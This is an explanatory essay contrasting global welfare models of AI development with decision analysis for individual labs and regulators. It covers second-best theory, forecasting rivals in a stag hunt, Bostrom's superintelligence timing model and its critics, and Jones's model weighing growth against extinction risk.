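# Global welfare models of AI development and decision analysis for particular actors

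## Two questions: what is best for the world, and what should this actor do?

A global welfare model calculates which course of AI development would produce the highest total welfare for the world, as if one decision maker, the planner, could choose it. An actor-specific decision analysis works out what one real decision maker should do, given its own options, information, aims and constraints. That actor may be a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), a regulator, a government, or a compute provider, which rents or sells computing capacity to AI developers. Both kinds of analysis start from the possibility that slowing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely but delay large gains in health and income.

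An answer to one question does not settle the other, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model finds that the world should slow down, it does not follow that a particular lab should slow down, even if that lab cares only about the world's welfare.

### What goes into each analysis

A global welfare model needs a welfare function, a choice variable, and constraints. The welfare function assigns a number to each possible future, usually by adding up how well everyone's life goes. The choice variable is what the planner sets, such as the date on which the world launches superintelligence in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's timing model. The constraints are facts the planner cannot change, such as how quickly safety research lowers the catastrophe probability (the chance, over a stated period, of the disaster that the model defines). The planner picks the permitted value of the choice variable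 with the highest expected welfare. Rival labs are not separate decision-makers in the model, because the planner sets everyone's speed at once.

Decision analysis grew out of military operations research and, from the late 1950s, the teaching of business decisions. One of its founders, Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls the questions he learned to ask in his first research job: what is the problem, who are the decision makers, and what advice would I give? The analyst lists the actor's options, the uncertain states of the world, a probability for each state, and a value for each outcome. Where other people's choices matter, the analyst adds a forecast of those too. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, write the whole thing as one formula. In a simplified notation, the actor chooses the option d that maximizes

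sum over a and s of π(a) × p(s | d, a) × u(d, a, s)

where a is what the others do, π(a) is the actor's probability that they do it, s is the outcome, p is the probability of that outcome given everyone's choices, and u is its value to the actor. If the others can see the actor's move before they make theirs, the forecast has to depend on that move, and π(a) becomes π(a | d).

The two analyses can differ in whose welfare counts, what the decision maker can choose, and how others respond. A planner counts everyone's welfare, while a company's board answers mainly to its owners and a regulator to its statute. The planner chooses the speed of every lab, while a lab chooses only its own, though it can also make offers, publish research or lobby. Other actors nearly always react to a lab's choice, but no one reacts to the planner's.

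Assuming that a lab is altruistic removes only the difference between its values and the planner's. The lab can have exactly the same welfare function as the planner and still have no control over what its rivals do when it stops.

### One pause, three options

In an invented example, the probability of catastrophe without any pause is 20 percent. Everything is measured in points of world welfare, where one point is the loss from one extra percentage point of that probability.

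| Option | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs pause | 10 (catastrophe probability falls from 20 to 10 percent) | 2 for delayed benefits | +8 |
| One lab pauses alone | 1 | 0.5 for delay, and 1 because a less careful lab takes the lead | −0.5 |
| One lab offers to pause if the others do | 1.2 (a 15 percent chance of the +8) | 0.2 for making the offer | +1.0 |

Every figure measures the whole world's welfare, so the lab here is purely altruistic. It agrees with the planner that a general pause would be worth 8 points, but its option set (the actions it can take) does not include "all labs pause". Within that set, unilateral restraint (pausing while its rivals stay free to choose their speed) does slight harm, and the conditional offer does some good.

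The two decision makers also need to know different things. The planner needs to know how much harm delay does, since a general pause is worthwhile if that harm is less than 10 points. A lab considering pausing alone needs to know how much harm a less careful leader would do, since pausing alone helps only if that harm is below 0.5 points. The planner's model leaves out this second harm because nobody takes the lead when everyone stops. It is also very hard to estimate to within half a point, so a real lab that did the calculation honestly would often not know whether pausing alone helps or hurts. The offer is much less sensitive to exact estimates. It is worth making as long as its chance of success is above 2.5 percent.

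Suppose the lab could find out in advance whether its rivals would accept the offer. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the actor learns something before making it. Raiffa taught it with a four-step tree: choose an experiment, see its result, choose an act, learn the truth. Here the experiment might be a round of private talks. There is a 15 percent chance that the lab learns the offer would succeed, in which case it makes the offer and gains 7.8 points. Otherwise it makes no offer and avoids losing 0.2 points. The expected gain is 1.17 points instead of 1.0, so the talks are worth at most 0.17 points. A great deal of effort can go into refining a planner's model without changing what any actor should do. For example, a better estimate of the loss from a general delay would be worth nothing to this lab unless the estimate might come out above about 8.7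 points, because below that the offer remains the best move.

A lab that cares only about its owners may refuse a pause that would benefit the world. If the owners receive one hundredth of any change in world welfare, and joining a general pause worth 8 points to the world would cost them the equivalent of 0.3 points in lost revenue, they would gain 0.08 points and lose 0.3, so they would refuse. Economists call this an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser does not count. A tax or a liability rule can change what the owners count. The altruistic lab faces a different obstacle, which these remedies would not remove, because it already counts everyone's welfare but cannot stop its rivals.

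### When one condition of the ideal fails

The lone pause goes wrong in a way economists know from Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 paper, "The General Theory of Second Best". An ideal allocation of resources requires several conditions to hold together. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when one of these conditions cannot be met, there is no general reason to satisfy the rest, and satisfying them can make matters worse. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, gives the example of a cook who planned a chocolate cake but forgot to buy chocolate. Rather than follow the rest of the recipe, the cook should bake something else or go to a bakery.

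The proof uses constrained maximization. Let welfare be F(x₁, …, xₙ) and the economy's production limit be Φ(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the optimum, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Φᵢ/Φₙ for every good i, where subscripts mark partial derivatives. This means that each good's relative value equals its relative cost. Now suppose that good 1 is stuck at F₁/Fₙ = k × Φ₁/Φₙ, with k different from 1, perhaps because a monopolist charges k times its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Maximizing under this extra constraint adds a term to the condition for each remaining good. The term measures how a change in that good affects the constraint. These terms vanish only in special cases, so the original condition is generally wrong for the other goods too. Lancaster's example, as Gradoz reports it, had one competitive sector, one monopoly that nobody could change and one regulated monopoly. The best price for the regulated monopoly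 was generally above marginal cost, rather than at marginal cost as in the textbook rule.

Lipsey's own illustration is about tariffs. Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, describes a small country that makes good X and imports Y and Z, with a fixed duty on Z. With no other distortions, the best duty on Y would be zero. With the duty on Z in place, the best duty on Y depends on what people consume together:

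- If Y goes with the home good X, the duty on Y should be higher than the duty on Z, because taxing Y also discourages the overuse of X.
- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the duty should lie between zero and the duty on Z.
- If Y goes with Z, the country should subsidize Y, which draws buyers back toward Z.

Zero is wrong in all three cases, and the right answer may lie on either side of it.

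The theorem applies to labs as it does to tariffs. The planner's ideal requires every lab to slow down, which is a separate condition for each lab. If the rivals don't slow down, slowing down the remaining lab is no longer guaranteed to help. The mathematics doesn't depend on markets, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem well beyond economic policy by separating the model from its economic interpretation. But people sometimes overstate the theorem, which does not show that a lone pause does harm. The loss of 0.5 points came from the particular numbers, and the same pause would have helped if the runner-up had been careful enough.

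Several economists have tried to defend the simple rule. For an uncertain lab, the most interesting attempt is Yew-Kwang Ng's from 1977. Suppose a policymaker knows that something has shifted the best policy away from the ideal rule but has no idea in which direction. If damage grows at an increasing rate with distance from the best policy, a wrong guess does more harm than a right guess does good, so the safest course is to keep to the ideal rule. On this argument, a lab with no idea how its rivals would respond should do what the planner would want of it. Lipsey replies that damage need not grow this way. In a standard version of his tariff example, Ng's argument works when the fixed duty is small and reverses when it is large. There is a simpler reply in the case of AI. Ng's argument requires ignorance about the direction, but a lab usually has some idea who would take the lead if it stopped,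 and how careful they are.

Another objection is that the theorem does not apply where the parts of a system do not affect one another. Lipsey accepts the logic but knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases of such independence in real economies. Whether a lab's action affects other labs is still a useful test. Better security on a lab's own servers probably changes its rivals' speed very little, so the planner's advice and the lab's analysis should nearly agree. A pause would affect rivals much more, so the two could differ widely.

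Other critics ask why anyone would design policy around an obstacle instead of removing it. The conditional offer is an attempt to remove the obstacle, and is the lab's best move in the example. Lipsey answers that real economies contain many obstacles, that nobody can remove them all at once, and that removing only some raises the same problem again.

He goes further on technology, arguing that firms doing research face uncertainty without well-defined probabilities, so the conditions for an efficient allocation cannot be stated until the results are known. Accepted in full, this argument would rule out any global welfare model of AI. Decision analysts would reject it, because they assign subjective probabilities to exactly such questions. Raiffa quotes the statistician Jimmy Savage in their defense: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." It is probably fair to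 conclude that a planner's model can show how an answer depends on its assumptions, but that the single best date or pace it gives deserves much less trust.

Lipsey advises using narrower aims than the welfare of the whole society, such as cutting a pollutant by a fixed amount at the lowest cost. This advice suits a pollution agency but is riskier for an AI lab, because a narrow aim would leave out the harm to everyone else. A lab can limit its options to those it can actually carry out and still judge each one by its effect on the world, as the altruistic lab did above.

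### Forecasting rivals, or solving for everyone

The 15 percent in the example is a forecast of what other people will choose, and theorists have long disagreed about whether such a number makes sense. Game theorists instead solve for everyone's choices together by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued against relying on such solutions. On their view, as *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) restates it, a player should assign probabilities to the other players' moves and then maximize expected utility, as in any other decision under uncertainty. Raiffa applied the same approach to negotiation. Zeckhauser (2017), in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*, describes this as a small change in which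 points in a decision tree that used to represent chance events now represent other people's decisions.

*Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games* (Larrouy and Lecouteux, 2017) uses a stag hunt, in which two players each choose between A and B. If both choose A, each gets 3. If both choose B, each gets 1. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so a player cannot decide from equilibrium alone and needs to forecast the other player's choice. If q is the probability that the other player chooses A, then the expected payoff is 3q for A and 1 + q for B, so A is better whenever q is above one half.

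A group of altruistic labs could be in much the same position. If each would do 0.5 points of harm by pausing alone, then "nobody pauses" is an equilibrium, even though all of them want a general pause. "Everybody pauses" may also be an equilibrium, if a single lab returning to full speed would undo enough of the benefit. Good values are compatible with both outcomes, so which one the labs reach depends on what each believes the others will do. Talks and public commitments can change those beliefs.

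The forecast could come from adversarial risk analysis, a method Banks and colleagues describe. The analyst takes one actor's side and models the rival's problem as the rival might see it, assigning probabilities to the rival's unknown aims, beliefs, and way of reasoning. A computer then draws many possible rivals and works out what each would do. If 150 out of 1,000 simulated sets of rival labs accepted the offer to pause, the forecast would be a 15 percent chance of acceptance. The method needs fewer inputs than a full game with private information. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a basic game in which n players move at once needs n − 1 probability distributions when the analyst advises one player, and n × (n − 1) when the analyst solves for all of them. With five labs, that is 4 distributions instead of 20.

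John Harsanyi, who had built much of the theory of games with private information, objected at once. In *Comment---Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he argued that a player who ignores equilibrium throws away valuable information, namely that the others are rational and expect everyone else to be. Forecasting a rival also leads to a regress, because a lab has to ask what the rival expects of the lab, which depends on what the rival thinks the lab expects of it, and so on. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, found that the standard way of constructing subjective probabilities does not apply to an adversary's choices, though they supplied a different construction that does.

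These objections limit the forecasting approach but don't defeat it. An analyst can treat "my rival reasons its way to an equilibrium" as one weighted hypothesis among several, which keeps Harsanyi's information. The regress also tends to be short in practice, and Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely reason more than two levels deep. Equilibrium analysis has weaknesses too. It usually assumes that all players know one another's beliefs, which is a strange assumption to make about companies that guard their plans.

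The right method depends largely on who is asking. An adviser to one lab, deciding this month whether to make an offer, needs a forecast. A regulator drafting a common rule (a limit that binds every competing lab at once) needs to know the equilibrium, meaning the outcome after each lab has adjusted to the rule and to the other labs. Economists use race models of competing labs to study such equilibria.

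### Four questions for any piece of advice

Advice about AI development comes from both kinds of analysis, and is often not labeled as one or the other. Four questions help show what a particular piece of advice is useful for.

- Who can carry it out? "The world should pause" names no one. A usable answer names an actor and an action in that actor's option set.
- Does it survive others' responses? The lone pause looked good until a less careful lab took the lead.
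- Which inputs drive it? If the answer changes sign within the range of reasonable guesses, those guesses matter more than the model. Some may be worth learning even when no single lab would pay to learn them. Lipsey points out that a state can gather such information once and pass it on for a fraction of what each user would have spent.
- Has anyone used it? Publication is a poor guide. In the early 1980s Raiffa chaired a committee of the US National Research Council on how the country handles large risks to society. Its draft of nearly 700 pages ran into trouble with reviewers and shrank to a report of about 50. But one member of the committee, William Ruckelshaus, went on to lead the Environmental Protection Agency, and he adopted several recommendations from the long draft.

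## When should the world launch superintelligence? Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom's timing model is a very pure global welfare model. The planner chooses only when the world launches superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and aims to give the people alive today as many more years of life as possible. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the illness will eventually do so, and the patient may die while waiting for a better surgeon. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to wide use.

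### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, the world either launches today or never does. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

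(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. Access to the longer life matters as much. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk write, asked why *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives it to everyone. If only one person in a hundred got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years and the limit would drop to 25 percent. Discounting future years also lowers the limit. At a rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses in later versions, the long life is worth about 33 years today and the ordinary one about 18, so the limit is 44 percent.

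### How long to wait for safety research

A later launch may be a safer one. To find the best date, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The catastrophe probability starts at p₀, and safety research cuts it by a constant fraction g each year. In continuous time this means p(t) = p₀e^(−rt), with r = −ln(1 − g). If the launch happens at time t, a person's expected remaining years are

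E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1/m₁ years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero and canceling common factors leaves

p(t) × (m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

and solving for t gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

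If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

The condition is easier to understand when rearranged as r × p = m₀(1 − p) − m₁. The left side is the speed at which waiting reduces the risk. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well, minus a small adjustment for the time people live while they wait. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the left side is larger.

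If safety work cuts the risk by 20 percent a year, r is about 0.223. With a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting at first lowers the risk at a rate of 4.5 percentage points a year, while the loss from delay is equivalent to 1.9 points a year, so the planner waits. The two rates become equal after about 3.2 years, when the risk is about 9.8 percent, and the planner launches then. If safety work cuts the risk by only 5 percent a year, waiting at first lowers it at a rate of 1.0 point a year and the loss from delay is still equivalent to 1.9 points, so the planner launches immediately, at a risk of 20 percent.

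The best choice switches between launching and waiting when safety research reduces the risk by about 9 percent a year. There is no agreed way to measure this rate for a catastrophe that has never happened, and informed people's estimates could easily differ by more than the gap between 5 and 20 percent. So a planner who knew the starting risk exactly might still not know whether to wait.

Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the longest delay the formula gives is about 3.3 years, when the risk falls by about 24 percent a year. The best delay is 2.6 years if the risk falls by 50 percent a year, 1.3 years at 90 percent, and under 10 months at 99 percent. A year of waiting causes more harm than it prevents when progress is slow, while fast progress soon makes the risk so low that reducing it further is worth less than the lives lost to delay.

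In Bostrom's model, launching at the best date adds little expected life compared with launching immediately. An immediate launch at 20 percent risk gives an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting the optimal 3.2 years raises this to about 1,169. The wait halves the chance that everyone dies, but nearly 8 percent of the people alive today die in the meantime, and the model gives a year of life lost either way the same weight.

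### What moves the date

Bostrom then changes what the planner values. Each row of this table adds one assumption to the row above. The first column of results comes from applying his formulas to the worked example, and the other two come from his tables.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 20% a year | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 3.2 years | 8 months | launch now |
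| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 3.7 years | 2.6 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 1.5 years | launch now | launch now |
| People are averse to risk | 2.7 years | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a successful launch would add, but it barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon, so it favors waiting. A better life after the launch favors launching earlier, but only up to a point. Once that life is good enough, the best date depends on the chance of reaching it, and further improvements hardly change the date. If the improvement in quality is large, discounting instead favors an earlier launch, because an impatient person dislikes putting off the better life.

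To model risk aversion, Bostrom makes the utility of a life proportional to x^0.74, where x is its number of discounted, quality-adjusted years. He takes this curve from studies in health economics. Each extra year adds slightly less utility than the one before, which reflects the fact that few people would flip a coin to decide whether they die today or live twice as long.

The last column of the table is a reason not to rely on this model for a date. Two planners could agree about the risk and how fast it is falling, yet one would launch today and the other would wait until the 2050s because only one of them discounts later years. In a note above *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Bostrom recommends not fixating on the specific numbers. He concludes from them that long waits make sense only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither very fast nor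 negligible.

A richer version of the model replaces the constant rate of safety progress with rates that differ before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) exists, and it lets developers pause between building AGI and deploying it widely. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes a burst of progress, in which the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the following year. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent for five years, and to 2 percent after that. If AGI existed today with a 20 percent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, exactly the length of the two fast stages combined.

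If the planner can also speed up the years before AGI, it often should. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years and an immediate launch would carry a 20 percent risk. The best plan is to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to pause late depends on a plausible claim about when safety work is most productive, but the advice to hurry beforehand has weaker support. The only downside of hurrying in the model is losing the safety research that would have filled the skipped years. The model omits the accidents or arms races that a rush could cause.

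The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate during it. With AGI already available at a risk of 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years, but it grows to 18 years if ordinary medicine has brought death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds. At 20 percent risk, the best pause shrinks from 1.3 years to under seven months if near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous and double the death rate.

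Bostrom's last extension adds safety tests. The planner doesn't know the true risk when AGI arrives and treats seven values from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely. A new test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue safety work if it keeps failing, rather than to set a date in advance. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it makes the launch two years earlier, with slightly more risk. Expected utility rises in all eight scenarios, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. This gain is another example of the value of information, and as Bostrom points out, the tests have value only if whoever controls deployment lets the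 results change the decision.

The best launch date also differs among people alive today. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so their best date is earlier than that of the young and comfortable. If the planner gives extra weight to those who are worse off, as many welfare functions do, the best date overall becomes earlier.

### Nobody holds the knob

So far the world has had, in effect, a knob marked with dates. Near the end of the paper Bostrom takes it away. Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, he writes, and trying to reach the ideal date could produce a much worse one. He puts this under the heading of the second best, and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Most of them fall into four groups:

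- Development continues somewhere worse, such as in secret projects, in less cooperative countries, or in the military if the rules exempt national security.
- The pause comes at the wrong time or leaves something out. An early pause that seems pointless uses up the willingness to pause later. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may leap ahead when the pause ends.
- The pause outlasts its purpose. It may harden into a permanent ban, or the machinery needed to enforce it may push the world toward totalitarianism.
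- The politics turn sour. Warnings lose credibility if no disaster follows, some campaigners become extreme, or AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research. He assigns no probabilities to the good or bad effects, so the list can't show that a pause would do harm on balance. One LessWrong commenter objected that several of the items describe a pause that fails, which is no argument against one that works. That objection is fair for a planner who can choose a pause that works, but a government or lab can only attempt one and has to count failure among the possible results.

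Bostrom then compares three pauses that someone could carry out. In the first, the front-runner uses its lead to take extra precautions. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But the pause would be short, since in early 2026 he judged it unclear which developer was ahead and put any lead at a few months.

A government moratorium could last much longer and carries more of the listed dangers, including bureaucracy and a shift to military work. Bostrom thinks a moratorium designed by technical officials is less likely to become permanent than one that grows out of a mass movement against AI. Allowing deployment only once a system meets a safety standard instead looks better in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

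An international ban with real verification would close the national security loophole, but it would also leave nowhere for development to continue, making a permanent halt more likely. Without strict enforcement, the least cooperative states would continue alone. Bostrom sees more promise in a short, limited pause. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers stood idle.

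Suppose a lab has a six-month lead and faces the risk in the worked example, 20 percent and falling by 20 percent a year. The lab cannot choose the planner's 3.2-year wait, because a rival can launch after six months whatever the lab does. Waiting six months lowers the risk only from 20 to about 17.9 percent, and gains about a third as many expected years of life as the planner's full wait would.

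The lab's decision also depends on how sure it is of its lead. Suppose a rival might catch up early and launch after three months, with a system that carries a 25 percent risk. If the lab cares only about the life expectancy of people alive today, as the planner does, it should wait the full six months only if the chance of the rival launching first is below about 17 percent. The case for waiting is much stronger if the six months come just after AGI arrives, when Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress. The risk then falls from 20 to about 13 percent, and waiting is worthwhile even if the rival has a 50 percent chance of launching first. The model can therefore help the lab decide when to use its lead. But the size of the lead and the rival's carefulness matter just as much to the decision, and neither appears in the formula for t*.

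Governments might use the model more modestly. Chip export controls, taxes on data centers and laws that make layoffs harder would all slow AI somewhat, whatever their main purpose. Bostrom suggests that officials weighing such measures would want to know whether a small delay is good or bad. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the basic formula makes it good if safety work cuts the risk by more than about 9 percent a year, but nobody can measure that rate. Bostrom concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

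### Who counts

Most criticism has concerned the welfare function. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people, and the loss of later generations doesn't make it worse. This surprised readers who knew his earlier work, in which he had argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

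In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means suggesting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that a certain calculation has a certain result. Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he finds no mention of consent in the paper.

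Several LessWrong commenters made similar points, and Bostrom replied to some of them. He regards the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible view, though he would not argue that it is correct, and he thinks it is worth working out what each component implies. He answered the complaint that a planner is operating without asking the patient by saying that one can analyze a patient's options without deciding who gets the final say. That is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but a less convincing defense of how he presents it, since the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this is true only if future people don't count.

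Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked humanity's whole future on a slim chance of living forever. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. He is probably right, judging by most national budgets. But as the commenter answered, caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

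Footnote 21 of the paper started a separate argument. In the basic model the launch kills either everyone or no one, but the footnote adds that the catastrophe probability could more generally stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One commenter took this literally. Under the launch-or-never test, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous. Yet a 97 percent chance of extinction is arguably worse, because the surviving 3 percent could have descendants.

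Bostrom replied that the test shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The commenter answered that the comparison applies equally to the later models, whatever risk remains at launch. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is when the risk is still about 32 percent. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the sum of each person's expected years is the same whether the whole species faces a given chance of death or that share of it is certain to die. Accounting for people's risk aversion about their own lifespans doesn't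 separate the two cases, since each person faces the same odds in both.

Even a small concern for future generations changes the best launch date a great deal. The same commenter recoded the timing model and assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent, falling by 10 percent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today would still expect about 1,000 more years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of nearly 19. The commenter also found an error in one of Bostrom's tables: for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the delay should be 31.4 years, not 14.3.

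Binder's earlier "A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk" (2021) counts only the survival of humanity. As Bostrom summarizes it, the model weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that some other catastrophe strikes first. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard, the yearly rate at which those other catastrophes occur. If safety means the chance that a launch goes well, this is nearly Bostrom's own condition, except that the hazard to civilization replaces each person's yearly 2.5 percent chance of dying. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If the risk of launching starts at 20 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, the best delay is 17 years, compared with 3.2 in Bostrom's model. If the risk falls by 5 percent a year instead, a planner who counts only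 existing people launches today, while one who cares only about humanity's survival waits 46 years.

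## How much risk is growth worth? Jones's planner

Bostrom's planner mostly counts years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), starts from income instead. Extra income matters less to people the more they already have. In Jones's model, changing how quickly it loses value can move the best policy from 40 years of AI to two.

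### How long to run the AI

The planner chooses one number, T, the years for which the world runs an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a constant hazard δ of extinction. Survivors keep the final level of consumption forever, and being dead has a utility of zero. The planner maximizes

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where the first term is the chance of survival, u is the utility of a year at a given level of consumption, c₀ is consumption today, N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. N and ρ multiply everything, so they don't affect the best T. Setting the derivative to zero gives

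v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. The planner runs the AI until v reaches g/δ, then stops permanently.

Jones sets g at 10 percent a year, about five times the historical American rate. For the hazard δ he tries 1 and 2 percent a year, values he calls "completely made up". The planner goes ahead at 1 percent, where g/δ is 10, but never starts at 2 percent, where it is 5, below the threshold of 6. The cutoff is a δ of about 1.7 percent.

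How long the AI then runs depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Jones uses u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. In the log case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. Jones chooses ū so that v is 6 today for each value of γ.

| γ | Run time, 1% hazard | Final consumption | Accepted extinction risk | Run time, 2% hazard |
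|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | none |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | none |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | none |

In each row, v has to rise from 6 to 10. With log utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so consumption needs to grow by only 57 percent.

Underestimating γ is worse than overestimating it. If the true value is 2 and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, expected welfare is 22 percent lower than if the planner had never started. If the true value is 1 and the planner stops after 4.5 years, welfare rises by about 3 percent instead of the possible 12 percent. A planner who thought the two values equally likely, and measured welfare relative to today's, would run the AI for about ten years and accept a risk of nearly 10 percent.

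Economists estimate γ from how people save, work and take financial risks, and most estimates are above 1. Applying those estimates here is a big extrapolation, because no one has observed people weighing extinction against 55 times their present income.

The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person consumes. With γ = 2, someone living on half the average American's consumption has a v of only 2.5, and would run the AI for about five years even at the 2 percent hazard. Jones gives the planner the average American's preferences, but most of the world is poorer.

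### What longer lives do to the answer

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts the AI or doesn't, and any extinction happens immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or jumps to infinity, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If U₀ is total welfare without the AI and U₁ is welfare after a successful launch, the highest extinction risk worth taking is 1 − U₀/U₁.

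| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

In the lower rows, even infinite wealth adds little to utility. With γ = 2, a year at today's American consumption has a utility of 6, and utility can't exceed 7, so no amount of money can raise the value of a year of life by more than a sixth.

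The gain from longer life has no such ceiling. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year plus the death rate, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 to 1.5 percent and makes the future worth about a third more. That alone justifies a risk of roughly 25 percent. If the AI is expected to cure diseases on this scale, the acceptable risk hardly depends on whether γ is 2 or 3. The main questions are then how much medicine would improve and whether it could improve that much without the dangerous AI.

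When Jones makes the planner more patient by lowering the discount rate by about 1.5 percentage points, the tolerated risk for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if lives stay the same length, but rises from 30 to 91 percent if they get longer. The rise occurs because the planner adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and fewer deaths with the same birth rate make the population grow faster forever. Jones shows that a steady population doesn't remove the effect entirely. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. Anyone who doubts that a larger population is a benefit in itself has reason to doubt both the 91 and the 50 percent figures.

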